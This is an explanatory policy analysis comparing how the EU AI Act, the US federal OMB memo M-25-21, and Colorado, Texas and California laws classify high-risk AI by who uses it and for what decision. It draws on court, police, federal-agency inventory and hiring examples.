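The entry on courts covers AI that helps a judicial authority either to research and interpret facts and law or to apply the law to a specific set of facts. A judicial authority is, roughly, an independent body that makes binding decisions in individual cases. The definition excludes the offices that manage courts. It also excludes competition and data-protection authorities, even though a court may later review their decisions. Prosecutors normally fall under the police heading, but some may also count as judicial authorities if national law makes them independent enough.

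The entry also covers bodies that settle disputes outside court, if the outcome has legal effects for the parties. It therefore covers an arbitrator's tool, because courts enforce arbitral awards, but usually not a mediator's, because the parties can leave without settling. The outcome need only bind one side, as in some consumer schemes where only the trader has to comply.

Lawyers' tools fall outside this high-risk category because lawyers act for their clients and not for the court. The European Commission says this about tools that help lawyers prepare documents for a judge. A tool that suggests precedents for a case is high-risk when a judge uses it but not when a lawyer does.

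The argument for this distinction is that a lawyer's mistake is more likely to be corrected, because the opposing lawyer and the judge can catch it, while a judge's mistake can be corrected only on appeal. The argument is weaker when the other side has no lawyer or the court is too busy to check citations.

An expert whom the court appoints, such as a psychologist reporting on a defendant, may be acting on the court's behalf, because the court sets the task and controls how the expert carries it out. A psychologist whom the defence hires is working for a party, even though the judge will read that report too. Software for writing such reports could therefore be high-risk for one psychologist and not for the other. Classification depends on the use the provider intends, so a company that markets its product for court-commissioned reports would presumably have to treat it as high-risk from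 the start.

The hardest line to draw is between searching and interpreting. A tool that retrieves statutes and judgments is generally outside the entry, because it gives access to the law without reasoning about it. A tool is interpreting when it assigns a meaning to the sources, resolves an ambiguity or draws a legal conclusion. The Commission's examples of interpreting include suggesting precedents from the facts of a case, and picking out the relevant legal issues and summarising the text.

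A tool's tier seems to depend largely on whether it analyses the facts of the pending case. A tool that lists judgments when a judge searches for "family maintenance" is a search engine, but one that takes the facts of a dispute and chooses the judgments that fit them is helping to apply the law. Both exempt and high-risk tools can produce summaries. The Commission considers a public case-law database with plain-language search and AI summaries of published decisions to be exempt, because it performs a narrow procedural task. A judge could still paste the facts of a case into that search box, but according to the Commission, the circumstances in which a judge uses a tool don't decide its tier. Providers therefore have certainty before they sell a product, although judges can put an exempt tool to high-risk use.

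The Commission sorts several other court tools in a similar way:

| Tool | Position in the draft |
|---|---|
| Drafts all or part of a judgment | High-risk |
| Generates draft decisions in small claims | High-risk |
| Transcribes hearings | Outside, although the Commission accepts that errors may affect fundamental rights |
| Builds a timeline from documents in the case file | Outside, if it draws no conclusions from them |
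| Assigns cases to judges by workload and specialism | Outside, unless it also assesses matters such as jurisdiction |
| Sorts new claims by type, such as contract or inheritance | Listed but exempt, unless it also recommends whether to admit the claim |
| Compares a judge's finished draft with the file and points out facts it doesn't address | Listed but exempt, if it doesn't suggest how to resolve them |
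| Answers visitors' questions on the court's website | Outside |

The last of these matters to people without a lawyer. A chatbot on a court's website may tell a tenant about deadlines and available remedies, and a wrong deadline could make her lose the case. The chatbot is outside the tier because it helps the tenant rather than the judge.

### The four users and the test

The eviction example shows how the conditions combine. The test depends on what the provider intends, so the table below assumes that companies build separate products on the same model and sell each for one job. (The draft has a separate rule for general-purpose systems.) Two variants, one for the judge and one for the officer, show how a change of task affects the result.

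| Product | Listed use? | Named user? | Exempt? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For judges: summarises the case file and suggests precedents | Yes, researching and interpreting facts and law | Yes | No, it can influence the judgment | High-risk |
| For judges: improves the style of a finished judgment | Doubtful | Yes | Yes, a person has already done the work | Not high-risk |
| For lawyers: finds helpful cases and drafts a brief | The work is similar | No | Doesn't arise | Not high-risk |
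| For police: turns rough notes into a report | Probably not, it only structures information | Yes | Doesn't arise | Probably not high-risk |
| For police: also rates how credible each witness is | Yes, evaluating the reliability of evidence | Yes | No | High-risk |
| For the public: answers questions about eviction | The work is similar | No | Doesn't arise | Not high-risk |

The judge's and the lawyer's research tools do much the same work and are classified differently only because of who uses them. Task matters for the two police products, which have the same user. The classification of the police report tool depends on a fairly generous reading of "structuring", because a language model that turns notes into prose also chooses what to include and how to describe it, and a prosecutor may later rely on that description. The European Commission doesn't discuss report-writing tools among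 its police examples, so a provider has to reason from its remarks on transcription and on arranging information.

This tier does not protect the neighbour. If the answer about Friday is wrong, she has to rely on other law, such as consumer protection.

### When the rules start

None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed their start for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It has been in force since 27 July 2026 and did not change Article 6(2), the filter conditions or the Annex III list.

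| Type of high-risk system | Date when duties apply |
|---|---|
| New stand-alone systems on the Annex III list | 2 December 2027 |
| New AI systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Other older systems | Only after a significant change to their design |

An older system is one that was already on the market or in service when the duties for its type began. The lawmakers said they delayed the duties mainly because the technical standards and the national authorities meant to enforce the rules were both late. A company that follows an official EU standard is presumed to comply with the law, so complying without one is harder and more expensive. According to the European Parliament's research service, the Commission requested the standards from Europe's standards bodies in May 2023, and the bodies missed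 deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest were still in development that month.

The rule for older systems may matter more than the delay. A provider that lawfully sold at least one unit of a product before the start date can keep selling it without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design hasn't changed. A company that sells its first reoffending score to a probation service in November 2027 would have until August 2030 to comply. A company that sells its first CV-screening tool to private employers in the same month would have no deadline until it significantly changed the design. Lawmakers based this difference only on who uses the system, and they were stricter with the state. The exemption may not last long for AI products, whose makers tend to update them often, but much depends on which updates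 regulators consider significant.

The new law also divides supervision partly by user and task. The Commission's AI Office now supervises most systems built on a general-purpose model if the same company or group makes both the model and the system. The exceptions are systems for the administration of justice and certain systems that police and border authorities provide themselves. If a large AI developer used its own model to build a research tool for judges, national regulators would oversee the tool while the AI Office oversaw the model.

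### Changing the list

Article 7 of the AI Act lets the Commission add or modify entries on the list without a full new law. It does this through a delegated act, a type of regulation that the Commission adopts under powers given to it by the Parliament and the member states' governments. A new use must belong to one of the eight existing areas and pose at least as much risk as the uses already listed. When it weighs the risk, the Commission must consider, among other things, how much power the user has over the people affected, whether those people can realistically opt out, and how easily someone can reverse the outcome. People give largely the same reasons for singling out courts and police, but Article 7 applies them to every area on the list.

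The Commission can also remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk, if this doesn't lower the overall level of protection. Under Article 6 it can change the filter conditions, but only on concrete and reliable evidence. The Commission holds these powers for five years from August 2024, and they renew automatically unless the Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, objects. Either can revoke the powers at any time. Either can also block an individual change within three months, or six if it extends the period.

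The Commission could therefore add gunshot detectors or crime maps if evidence showed that they were as dangerous as the tools already on the list. The wording of Article 7 probably also allows it to extend the entry on courts to lawyers' research tools, since these belong to the same area. Creating a ninth area would take a new law, and the Commission has until 2 August 2028 to report on whether one is needed.

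## US federal agencies: which government uses count as high-impact

The US federal government has set rules for its own agencies' use of AI, but it has no counterpart to the AI Act's list, which applies to companies as well as public bodies. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises federal agencies, issued the current rules on 3 April 2025 in a memo called *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, usually known by its number, M-25-21.

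The memo applies only to federal agencies. An agency's use of AI is "high-impact" when the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with serious effects on rights or safety. Agencies must test and monitor these uses, and they have few special duties for the rest.

### Which users the memo covers

The memo covers the whole executive branch, including independent regulators, and AI that others develop or use on an agency's behalf. It doesn't cover Congress or the courts. Its definition of "agency", which OMB took from federal statute, also excludes the governments of Washington, D.C. and the territories, and government-owned sites that contractors operate, such as some defence laboratories.

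None of the four chatbot users in the eviction example works for a federal agency, so the memo doesn't apply to them. State law and the courts' own rules may apply to the judge and the police officer. The memo also wouldn't have applied to the Florida, Kentucky and Detroit police whose face-recognition matches led to wrongful arrests, although it would cover the same search by the FBI.

The memo excludes AI that is part of a "national security system", a legal category that includes many military and intelligence computer systems. Intelligence agencies are exempt from all the high-impact rules, but the Defense Department isn't, so software it uses to screen civilian job applicants could count as high-impact. The department doesn't have to publish a list of its AI uses, though, so outsiders have little chance of finding out how it labels them.

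### The "principal basis" test

AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for something an agency decides or does, and if the result is binding or has legal, material or other significant consequences for one of six things:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
- access to critical government services
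- health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets, including classified information.

The two conditions roughly match the two factors in the severity formula for coercive power. "Principal basis" corresponds to the chance that an error reaches a decision, and "significant effect" to the harm the decision can do. The memo sets a minimum for each factor instead of multiplying them, so a tool with a small influence on many serious decisions can fall outside the high-impact tier.

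OMB doesn't define "principal", but "a principal basis" is less demanding than "the principal basis", because a decision can have more than one. A score that counts as much as an interview could qualify. Under the memo, a use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. Even so, the test is harder to meet than the EU's, which generally requires only that a system materially influence a decision.

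The memo lists 15 categories that OMB presumes to be high-impact. The law-enforcement category includes risk assessments of individuals, identifying suspects, forecasting crime, tracking private vehicles over time, biometric identification, monitoring social media, digital forensics, detecting weapons, and decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. It is broader in places than the European Commission's draft, which would generally leave crime maps, number-plate readers and software that recovers deleted data outside the police category.

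Other entries cover medical diagnosis, immigration risk assessments, loans and benefits, benefit fraud detection, and federal hiring and firing. Another covers translation that directly informs an agency's decision.

Two things weaken the presumption that listed uses are high-impact. It applies only where AI "serves as a principal basis" for a decision, so an agency must settle the hardest part of the test before it can rely on the presumption. An official can also remove a listed use from the high-impact tier by sending written reasons to the agency's chief AI officer. The agency must publish a summary of this determination, but it must send OMB the full document only if asked.

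### What the label requires

An agency must do seven things for a high-impact use:

- test the AI before deploying it, under conditions that reflect real use
- complete an impact assessment, which someone in the agency who didn't help develop the AI must review and a named official must sign
- monitor the AI for poor performance and harm to rights
- train the staff who use it
- provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe
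- give people affected by a decision a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate
- let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to put these practices in place. After that, they had to stop any high-impact use that didn't comply.

An agency can keep using high-impact AI without following all seven required practices in two cases. A pilot is exempt if it is limited in scale and duration, the chief AI officer has certified it, people can opt in or out when possible, and the agency applies the practices where it can. The chief AI officer can also waive a practice for a particular system. The officer must find in writing that the practice would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations, report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, and renew it every year.

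### What changed from 2024

The memo replaced a Biden administration OMB memo, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), and merged the older memo's two overlapping categories, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting".

| | 2024 memo | 2025 memo |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Output is a principal basis for a decision | The same |
| Presumed list covers | AI that controls or significantly influences an outcome | AI that is a principal basis for a decision |
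| Who can take out a listed use | Only the chief AI officer, after a documented risk assessment | An appropriate official, in writing to the chief AI officer |
| Telling people that AI contributed to a decision against them | Required for rights-impacting AI | Not required |
| Choice of a human alternative | Required for rights-impacting AI where practicable, with exceptions such as fraud detection | Not required |
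| Testing for different results across demographic groups | Required for rights-impacting AI | No separate duty, but the impact assessment covers civil rights |
| Pilots | No general exemption | Exempt under conditions |

"Principal basis" is therefore not a new phrase. The important change is in the presumed list. The 2024 memo presumed that a tool was in the tier if it significantly influenced the choice of suspects, and the chief AI officer had to justify taking it out. Under the 2025 memo, an agency can conclude that the same tool only provides leads, in which case the presumption does not apply.

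The new list is also shorter and no longer names gunshot detection, prison monitoring, predictions of who will become a crime victim, or AI that detects emotions or deception. Some of these may still fit a broader entry or the general definition. The EU classes AI lie detectors for police as high-risk, but an American agency would have to use the general definition to decide whether one is high-impact.

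### The 2025 inventory

Agencies must list their AI uses every year, and OMB combines the lists in one file on GitHub. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) counts 3,611 uses in the file for 2025, of which 445 are high-impact. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a public register built from the same file, has the same totals and also counts 110 uses that agencies marked as presumed high-impact but not actually so.

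The high-impact share was therefore 12.3%. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), by Valerie Wirtschafter, puts the 2024 share at 16.5%, or 351 uses. The narrower rule seems to explain the fall, but several things complicate that reading.

The 2024 figure depends on which version of that year's inventory is used. The CIO Council's *AI in Action*, a summary from the federal government's chief information officers, put the share of 2024 uses that could affect rights or safety at about 13%, which would mean almost no fall since then. The different versions are also why Government Executive reports 105% growth in the number of uses and Brookings reports 69%.

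NASA also accounts for part of the fall. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425, mainly because it began including research projects, and only one of the 425 is high-impact. Without NASA, the 2025 high-impact share would be 13.9%, so its new reporting explains more than a third of the drop from 16.5%.

Agencies moved fairly few existing uses out of the high-impact tier. Wirtschafter matched more than 1,000 uses across 2024 and 2025 by agency and name. Of those with a rights or safety label in 2024, 175 (85%) kept an equivalent label and 32 lost it. Adding all 32 back would raise the high-impact share for 2025 only to 13.2%. But the 32 include nine law-enforcement uses at the Justice Department, among them software that sorts threats for FBI field offices. For more than half of the 32, the agency justified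 the change by saying that the output wasn't the principal basis for a decision.

The differences between agencies are much larger than the change between years.

| Agency | Reported uses | High-impact | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 367 | 215 | 59% |
| Justice | 314 | 114 | 36% |
| Homeland Security | 238 | 55 | 23% |
| Energy | 340 | 29 | 9% |
| Health and Human Services | 447 | 2 | 0.4% |
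| NASA | 425 | 1 | 0.2% |

Some of this is because the agencies do different work. Veterans Affairs runs hospitals, while much of what Health and Human Services does is research, regulation and grants. But it's still hard to believe that a department with 89 health and medical uses has only two that affect anyone's health, benefits or rights this much. The agencies probably interpret the test differently.

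The public can't easily check whether agencies have classified their uses correctly, because the entries contain so little detail. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found an FBI tool whose output the Justice Department described only as "text". An agency is supposed to look at the specific output when it applies the test, but "text" could describe a list of suspects or an edited memo.

Information on safeguards is also incomplete. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed uses lacked some of the required information. AI Analytics found that about 71% of the safeguard fields for the 445 uses were blank, and that only 16 uses had an established appeal process. These figures overstate the problem, because OMB requires those fields only for fully deployed uses, and many of the 445 are still pilots or in development.

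### The April 2026 deadline

FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done by 3 April 2026. Its report, *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, describes several ways of dealing with uses that didn't comply.

Some agencies documented safeguards for their high-impact uses or stopped those uses. Veterans Affairs filled in the safeguard fields for 90 deployed uses, including tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams, and moved four others back to development or retired them. The Labor Department said it had paused or discontinued any non-compliant uses. The State Department retired one of its three high-impact uses, but its entries for the other two had no information about appeals. NASA said the right safeguards were in place for its single high-impact use, but its inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review.

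Other agencies relabeled uses as not high-impact. The Energy Department had two deployed high-impact uses, both at Oak Ridge National Laboratory: Copilot for Microsoft 365, an AI assistant built into office software, and Copilot Studio, a tool for building assistants. In its April inventory, the department marked both as not high-impact, so the seven practices no longer applied to them. It didn't answer FedScoop's request for comment. The Environmental Protection Agency also relabeled a records-management system.

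The Energy Department's original label for the office assistant may have been too cautious, because staff mostly use such a product to draft and summarise. Copilot Studio is harder to judge, because its effect on people depends on what staff build with it. The timing matters in both cases, because the department changed the labels in the same month that they began to trigger requirements, and the official who applies the label works for the agency that has to meet those requirements.

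The departments of Homeland Security, Justice, Commerce, Transportation, and Health and Human Services had posted no update when FedScoop published its report. Homeland Security and Justice together account for 169 of the 445 high-impact uses, or 38%, and do most of the federal government's police work. Homeland Security's uses include Mobile Fortify, an app that agents use to photograph someone and search for a biometric match. Homeland Security had been operating under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days, but the deadline had been public for a year.

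Agencies have hardly used waivers. In the autumn of 2025, FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* found that most of the 20 agencies whose compliance plans it reviewed had a process for waivers, but none said that it had granted one. By April, FedScoop had found one, for a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. But the Energy Department classes that tool as not high-impact, so it didn't need a waiver. An agency has little reason to ask for a waiver, which it must justify, publish and renew every year, if it can instead make a one-time decision to reclassify the tool as not high-impact.

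### Common uses and the chatbots on federal desks

The count of 3,611 leaves out much everyday AI use. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* lists 20 common uses, each of which an agency can report once even if many offices use AI for it. They include writing first drafts, summarising long reports, transcribing meetings, sorting email, generating code and searching for agency information. OMB allows this because it considers individual reports on every use of off-the-shelf software impracticable. An agency must still report any high-impact use individually.

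This is a sensible way to cut paperwork, but the tools have spread widely. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, told a conference in April that more than three quarters of the 24 agencies under the Chief Financial Officers Act had each given at least 10,000 employees a major chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Copilot or Gemini, in 2025, so at least 180,000 federal employees had one. The Department of Energy's *DOE AI Use Case Inventory* at least gives estimated licence counts for its common uses, in a separate spreadsheet.

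If each of those 180,000 people asks for five drafts or summaries a week, that makes about 45 million a year. If only one in a thousand concerns a benefit claim, an asylum file or a disciplinary case, 45,000 a year would relate to a decision about a person. The memo would cover any of these in which the AI's text became a principal basis for the decision. But employees summarise an asylum seeker's file in the same chat window, and in the same way, as any long report, so the agency will know the difference only if they report it. The high-impact test also does not consider the number of uses, which is the first factor in the expected-harm formula.

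### The dispute over "principal basis"

Wirtschafter told FedScoop that "principal basis" is "extremely narrow as a definition". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist at Haverford College who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, objects that most AI in government informs a person who then decides, and that it can be very hard to tell how much the AI contributed. She thinks the wording confuses some officials and gives others a loophole, and that it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all.

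Friedler's question is easier to answer, but it would cover far more uses of AI. An official who decides a case has probably used AI-assisted search, spell-checking or email sorting along the way. Because so many officials have access to chatbots, a large share of office work would need an impact assessment, and agencies would either fill out the forms mechanically or give up useful tools.

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human-resources agency, has made the fullest case for reading the high-impact standard narrowly. In *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, OPM complains that federal hiring takes 87 days on average and that agencies have been too cautious about the standard. Its memo of 27 August 2026, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, explains how to apply the standard to hiring, which is on the list of uses presumed to be high-impact.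 According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), the memo concludes that AI used to write job announcements, evaluate applicants or check files before an offer is generally not high-impact.

OMB's memo states that human oversight doesn't take a use out of the high-impact tier. OPM accepts this but argues that if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and then adopts the AI's work, the AI's output is no longer a principal basis for the decision, because the official's own review justifies it.

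An official can meet OPM's condition for the people who get an interview. Suppose that 400 people apply for a job and the software recommends 20 of them. If she reads those 20 files carefully, she has reviewed the evidence on those applicants, but the other 380 were rejected on the software's ranking alone. To meet the condition for them too, she would have to read their files, and then the software would save her very little time. The more time such a tool saves, the less likely it is that somebody has independently reviewed its output.

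Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, generally welcomed OPM's guidance but called its treatment of applicant evaluation the "most striking example" of the problem. He argued that summaries and recommendations about a candidate will probably affect who gets the job, but the safeguards don't cover the tool that produces them. He and OPM agree that labeling a tool high-impact doesn't prohibit its use. In the EU, software that filters job applications normally counts as high-risk even if a person checks the result.

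Agencies could settle some of these arguments by having officials decide a sample of cases both with and without the AI. If the decisions often differed, the output would clearly be a principal basis for them, even if the workflow chart suggested otherwise. But the memo requires testing only after an agency has labelled a use high-impact, so an agency can decide on the label without this evidence.

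Officials in the same agency can disagree about whether a use is high-impact, as they did at the Small Business Administration (SBA), which backs loans to small firms. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the SBA had not listed in its inventory a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic relief loans. The agency's inspector general, an internal watchdog, concluded in September that the pilot was high-impact. SBA managers told the inspector general that it wasn't, although the model might flag loans as fraudulent.

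The managers' view is understandable if a flag only prompts someone to open a file, but the Dutch tax administration's model did the same job and influenced which parents faced ruinous demands. OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses also includes detecting fraud against government services. The SBA accepted all of the inspector general's recommendations, including one for a better way to identify high-impact uses. Even with the new high-impact label, the project could avoid the seven practices for as long as it met the conditions for a pilot.

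## Sorting by the decision being made, whoever makes it

A supermarket that rejects a job applicant because software ranked her low has no duties under the federal memo. Task-based laws apply according to the kind of decision, whoever makes it. Their supporters argue that a model does no harm until someone uses its output to make a decision about a person, such as refusing them a loan, a flat or a job, so the law should apply at that point.

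Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, makes this case for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups and would gain from light rules on companies that build models. He argues that American law has usually worked this way. Congress put no duties on TCP/IP, the protocol that carries internet traffic, but people are still liable for crimes they commit online. The law punishes people who attack others with hammers, but it doesn't tell manufacturers how to make hammers. He also argues that rules triggered by the mathematics behind a model favour large companies, which can assign dozens of lawyers to compliance, and do nothing to make a fraudster more liable.

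The hammer example favors regulating use, but American regulators also set rules for how companies build cars and aircraft, because driving tests and speed limits don't fix bad brakes. Regulators have long controlled how products are used, but that doesn't mean such controls are enough.

A stronger argument is that developers can't foresee what people will do with a general-purpose model. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted in Willison (2024), says that a model's creator can no more rule out harmful use than the maker of a word processor can. An essay in Fortune (2026) argues that a test before release can't cover tools that don't exist yet. Jeremie Harris, an AI safety entrepreneur, also told Canadian legislators that nobody can list every use of ChatGPT (openparliament.ca), but he drew the opposite conclusion, that regulating uses one at a time is a losing game of whac-a-mole, at least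 for the most extreme risks.

Supporters also point out that existing law governs many of these decisions. American employers answer for discrimination under the Civil Rights Act of 1964, lenders under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and landlords under the Fair Housing Act, whether they decide by hand or with software. In 2024 a federal judge in California let a rejected applicant sue Workday, which makes hiring software, on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. An article on Tech Policy Press notes that HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, already applies to AI tools that handle patients' records.

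Perault mostly favors enforcing such laws better and passing new ones only where there is evidence of a risk. But an applicant who doesn't know that software ranked her is unlikely to sue. Colorado's legislature tried to close this gap by giving companies duties that apply before anyone proves harm.

### Colorado's 2024 act

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined a high-risk system as one that makes a "consequential decision" or is a "substantial factor" in making one. A decision was consequential if it had a significant effect on whether a Colorado resident got education, employment, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services, or on their cost or terms.

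An AI output was a substantial factor if it assisted in making the decision and was capable of altering the outcome. That is a much lower threshold than the federal memo's "principal basis". A one-line interview summary could meet it if an employer relied on the summary, even if the employer also read the notes. The act exempted narrow procedural tasks and tools that look for patterns in past decisions, much as the EU's filter does.

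Developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in treatment or impact on grounds such as race, age or disability. Developers had to give deployers documentation on training data, testing and known limitations. If a developer learned that its system had probably caused discrimination, it had 90 days to tell the attorney general and its customers.

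Deployers had more to do. They needed a risk-management programme, an impact assessment every year and after each substantial change, and a yearly check for discrimination. They had to tell people about the AI before the decision. If the decision went against someone, the deployer had to give the main reasons and the data sources, and offer a chance to correct errors and appeal.

The list of decisions did not mention arrest, bail or sentencing, although few decisions about a person are more serious. The act would probably not have covered software like COMPAS, which scores people's risk of reoffending. The omission is a flaw in the list, since a legislature that sorts by task can include sentencing.

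### From impact assessments to notices

Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024 but expressed reservations. According to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, attempts to amend the act failed in the 2025 session. In a special session that August, legislators postponed the act's start from 1 February to 30 June 2026.

The act was never enforced. xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, challenged it in federal court. The Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 26-189 Fiscal Note* (2026), an official cost estimate, reports that on 27 April the court ordered the attorney general not to enforce the act until he had finished writing rules and the court had ruled in the case. Four days later, senators introduced a replacement bill. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the bill's official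 page, shows that the House passed it 57 to 6 and Polis signed it on 14 May.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) keeps the idea of a consequential decision and drops most of the preventive duties.

| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Required influence | AI output assists the decision and could alter the outcome | AI output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome |
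| Reasonable care against discrimination | Developers and deployers | No such duty, though existing discrimination law applies |
| Risk programme and impact assessments | Required of deployers | Not required |
| Notice before a decision | To the consumer | A prominent public notice is enough |
| After an adverse decision | Reasons, correction of data, appeal | Account of the AI's role within 30 days, correction of data, human review where commercially reasonable |
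| Legal services | On the list | Not on the list |

The new law gives a rejected applicant information but does little to improve the software before it scores her. Her right of correction lets her fix a wrong employment date but not demand a change to the score itself.

The new duties begin on 1 January 2027. Most of the old text remains law until then, so the 2024 duties seem to have formally taken effect in June. But only the attorney general can enforce them, and the court order bars him from doing so. The order also covers any law that amends the 2024 act, so unless the court has ruled by January, companies will have new duties that nobody can yet enforce.

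Even after that, enforcement may be weak. Individuals can't sue under the act, and until 2030 the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before acting. The penalty for a violation is up to $20,000. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, which pays for a lawyer working two fifths of full time to write the rules, and assumed that existing staff would handle complaints. Perault's advice to put resources into enforcement would apply here too.

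### Texas puts many of the duties on government

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, began as a bill much like Colorado's, but legislators dropped the high-risk tier before passing it in 2025. The act bans anyone from developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage suicide or crime. An unequal effect on a protected group does not by itself prove intent to discriminate.

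Several other duties in these provisions apply to public bodies but not to private companies that do the same thing. A state agency must tell people when they are dealing with AI, though health-care providers have a similar duty. Government may not use AI for social scoring, and it may not identify people from biometric data or images gathered from public sources without their consent if doing so would infringe their legal rights.

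Texas therefore regulates AI by user where the state is involved, and by intent elsewhere. This costs businesses little, but it doesn't address the most common problem with ranking software, which is that it can disadvantage a group without anyone intending it.

### One ranking tool, two employers

Suppose a company sells a program that reads job applications and ranks them. A police force uses it to recruit constables and a supermarket chain uses it to recruit shelf stackers. Each employer reads only the highest-ranked applications.

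The EU's AI Act treats both uses as high-risk. Its entries on recruitment and credit scoring apply regardless of who the user is. The police force's tool is high-risk because it selects workers, and the heading on law enforcement is irrelevant.

Colorado's 2026 act also includes employment in its list of decisions. The supermarket is clearly a deployer. The police force is probably covered too, although the act's definition of a deployer as "a person doing business in Colorado" leaves some doubt. The list of decisions includes public benefits, which governments provide, and the Colorado Municipal League's *2026 Colorado Laws Enacted Affecting Municipal Governments* (2026) counts the act among new mandates on towns and cities.

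California's new rules on automated decisions also begin on 1 January 2027. They bind only businesses covered by the state's privacy law, such as those with annual revenue above roughly $28 million, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), a column for an association of privacy professionals.

| Rule | Police force | Supermarket chain |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | High-risk | High-risk |
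| Colorado, 2026 act | Probably covered | Covered |
| California rules | Not covered, because a police force isn't a business | Covered if no one meaningfully reviews the ranking |
| Texas act | Ban on intentional discrimination | Ban on intentional discrimination |
| US federal memo | Only a federal force, such as the FBI | Not covered |

Equal treatment makes sense from the applicant's side, because someone wrongly rejected loses a job either way. Suppose the chain gets 100,000 applications a year, the force gets 2,000, and the program wrongly rejects 3 in 100 applicants. The chain would then wrongly reject 3,000 people a year and the force 60, so a rule covering only police tools would miss 98% of the errors.

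The two employers differ more in the harm that wrongly accepted applicants can do. A bad shelf stacker costs the shop money, but a violent constable can hurt people who weren't applicants. Colorado's act doesn't cover those people, because its remedies go to the person who received an adverse decision. The ranking may contribute little to this harm, since background checks and training should catch some bad recruits, but a rule based on the decision about the applicant can't address it.

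### Proving that the tool mattered

A task-based law, like the federal memo, needs a measure of how much the AI contributed to a decision. Colorado's 2024 test was whether the AI's output could alter the outcome, while its 2026 test is whether the output did, which is harder to know.

In August, the Colorado Department of Law proposed two ways to decide whether an automated system's output influenced a decision (*Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, 2026). Both presume influence unless the company rebuts the presumption. According to Byte Back (2026), a privacy-law blog, they differ mainly in how hard the presumption is to rebut. The department chose the version that is easier to rebut in its interim draft of 6 October. Under that draft, the law presumes influence if the output concerned the person, the decision-maker looked at it and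 the decision was consistent with it.

In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that the presumption confuses correlation with causation. It also applies when a reviewer independently reaches the same answer as the system.

He has a point, particularly in hiring. Suppose 100 people apply for ten jobs and the software recommends ten of them. A manager who glanced at the list and then chose ten people by lot would agree with the software on 82 of the 100 applicants, on average, because most applicants are rejected either way. Frequent agreement alone is therefore weak evidence that the manager relied on the software.

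But the presumption only determines who has to produce the evidence, and the employer, unlike the applicant, knows how its manager worked. The interim draft lets the employer rebut the presumption by showing, for instance, that the manager independently reviewed substantial information. Crenshaw would remove the consistency trigger, which would leave the attorney general to prove what a recruiter was thinking. A company that does careful reviews will have to keep records of them, which seems a reasonable burden.

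California's threshold is much higher, as its rules apply only if the software substantially replaces human judgement. A business avoids them if the reviewer understands the output, considers it with other relevant information and has the authority to change the result. The supermarket could therefore leave California's tier by training its recruiters to review the output this way, as long as they actually do so, but it might remain in Colorado's.

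A low bar also has drawbacks. *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, raises the objection that rules based on use often end up far broader than rules for models. Colorado's government ran into this problem. Its analysts assumed in 2024 that the act would not apply to any existing state computer system. Software companies then added generative AI to ordinary products, and the state's technology office had to catalogue the products and assess their risks.

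### Harm without a decision

Some harm from AI involves no decision about anyone's job, loan or home, such as when a chatbot gives a tenant the wrong deadline or a fraudster clones a voice. Colorado's 2026 act leaves out a general chatbot if nobody markets it for consequential decisions and its terms of use forbid using it for them. Legislators wrote a separate law for chatbots, House Bill 26-1263, which sorts by type of product.

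The act also says that activities relating to fraud-prevention technology aren't consequential decisions. The model in the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal was one of the most harmful scoring systems on record, and an agency could argue that this exclusion would cover a model like it.

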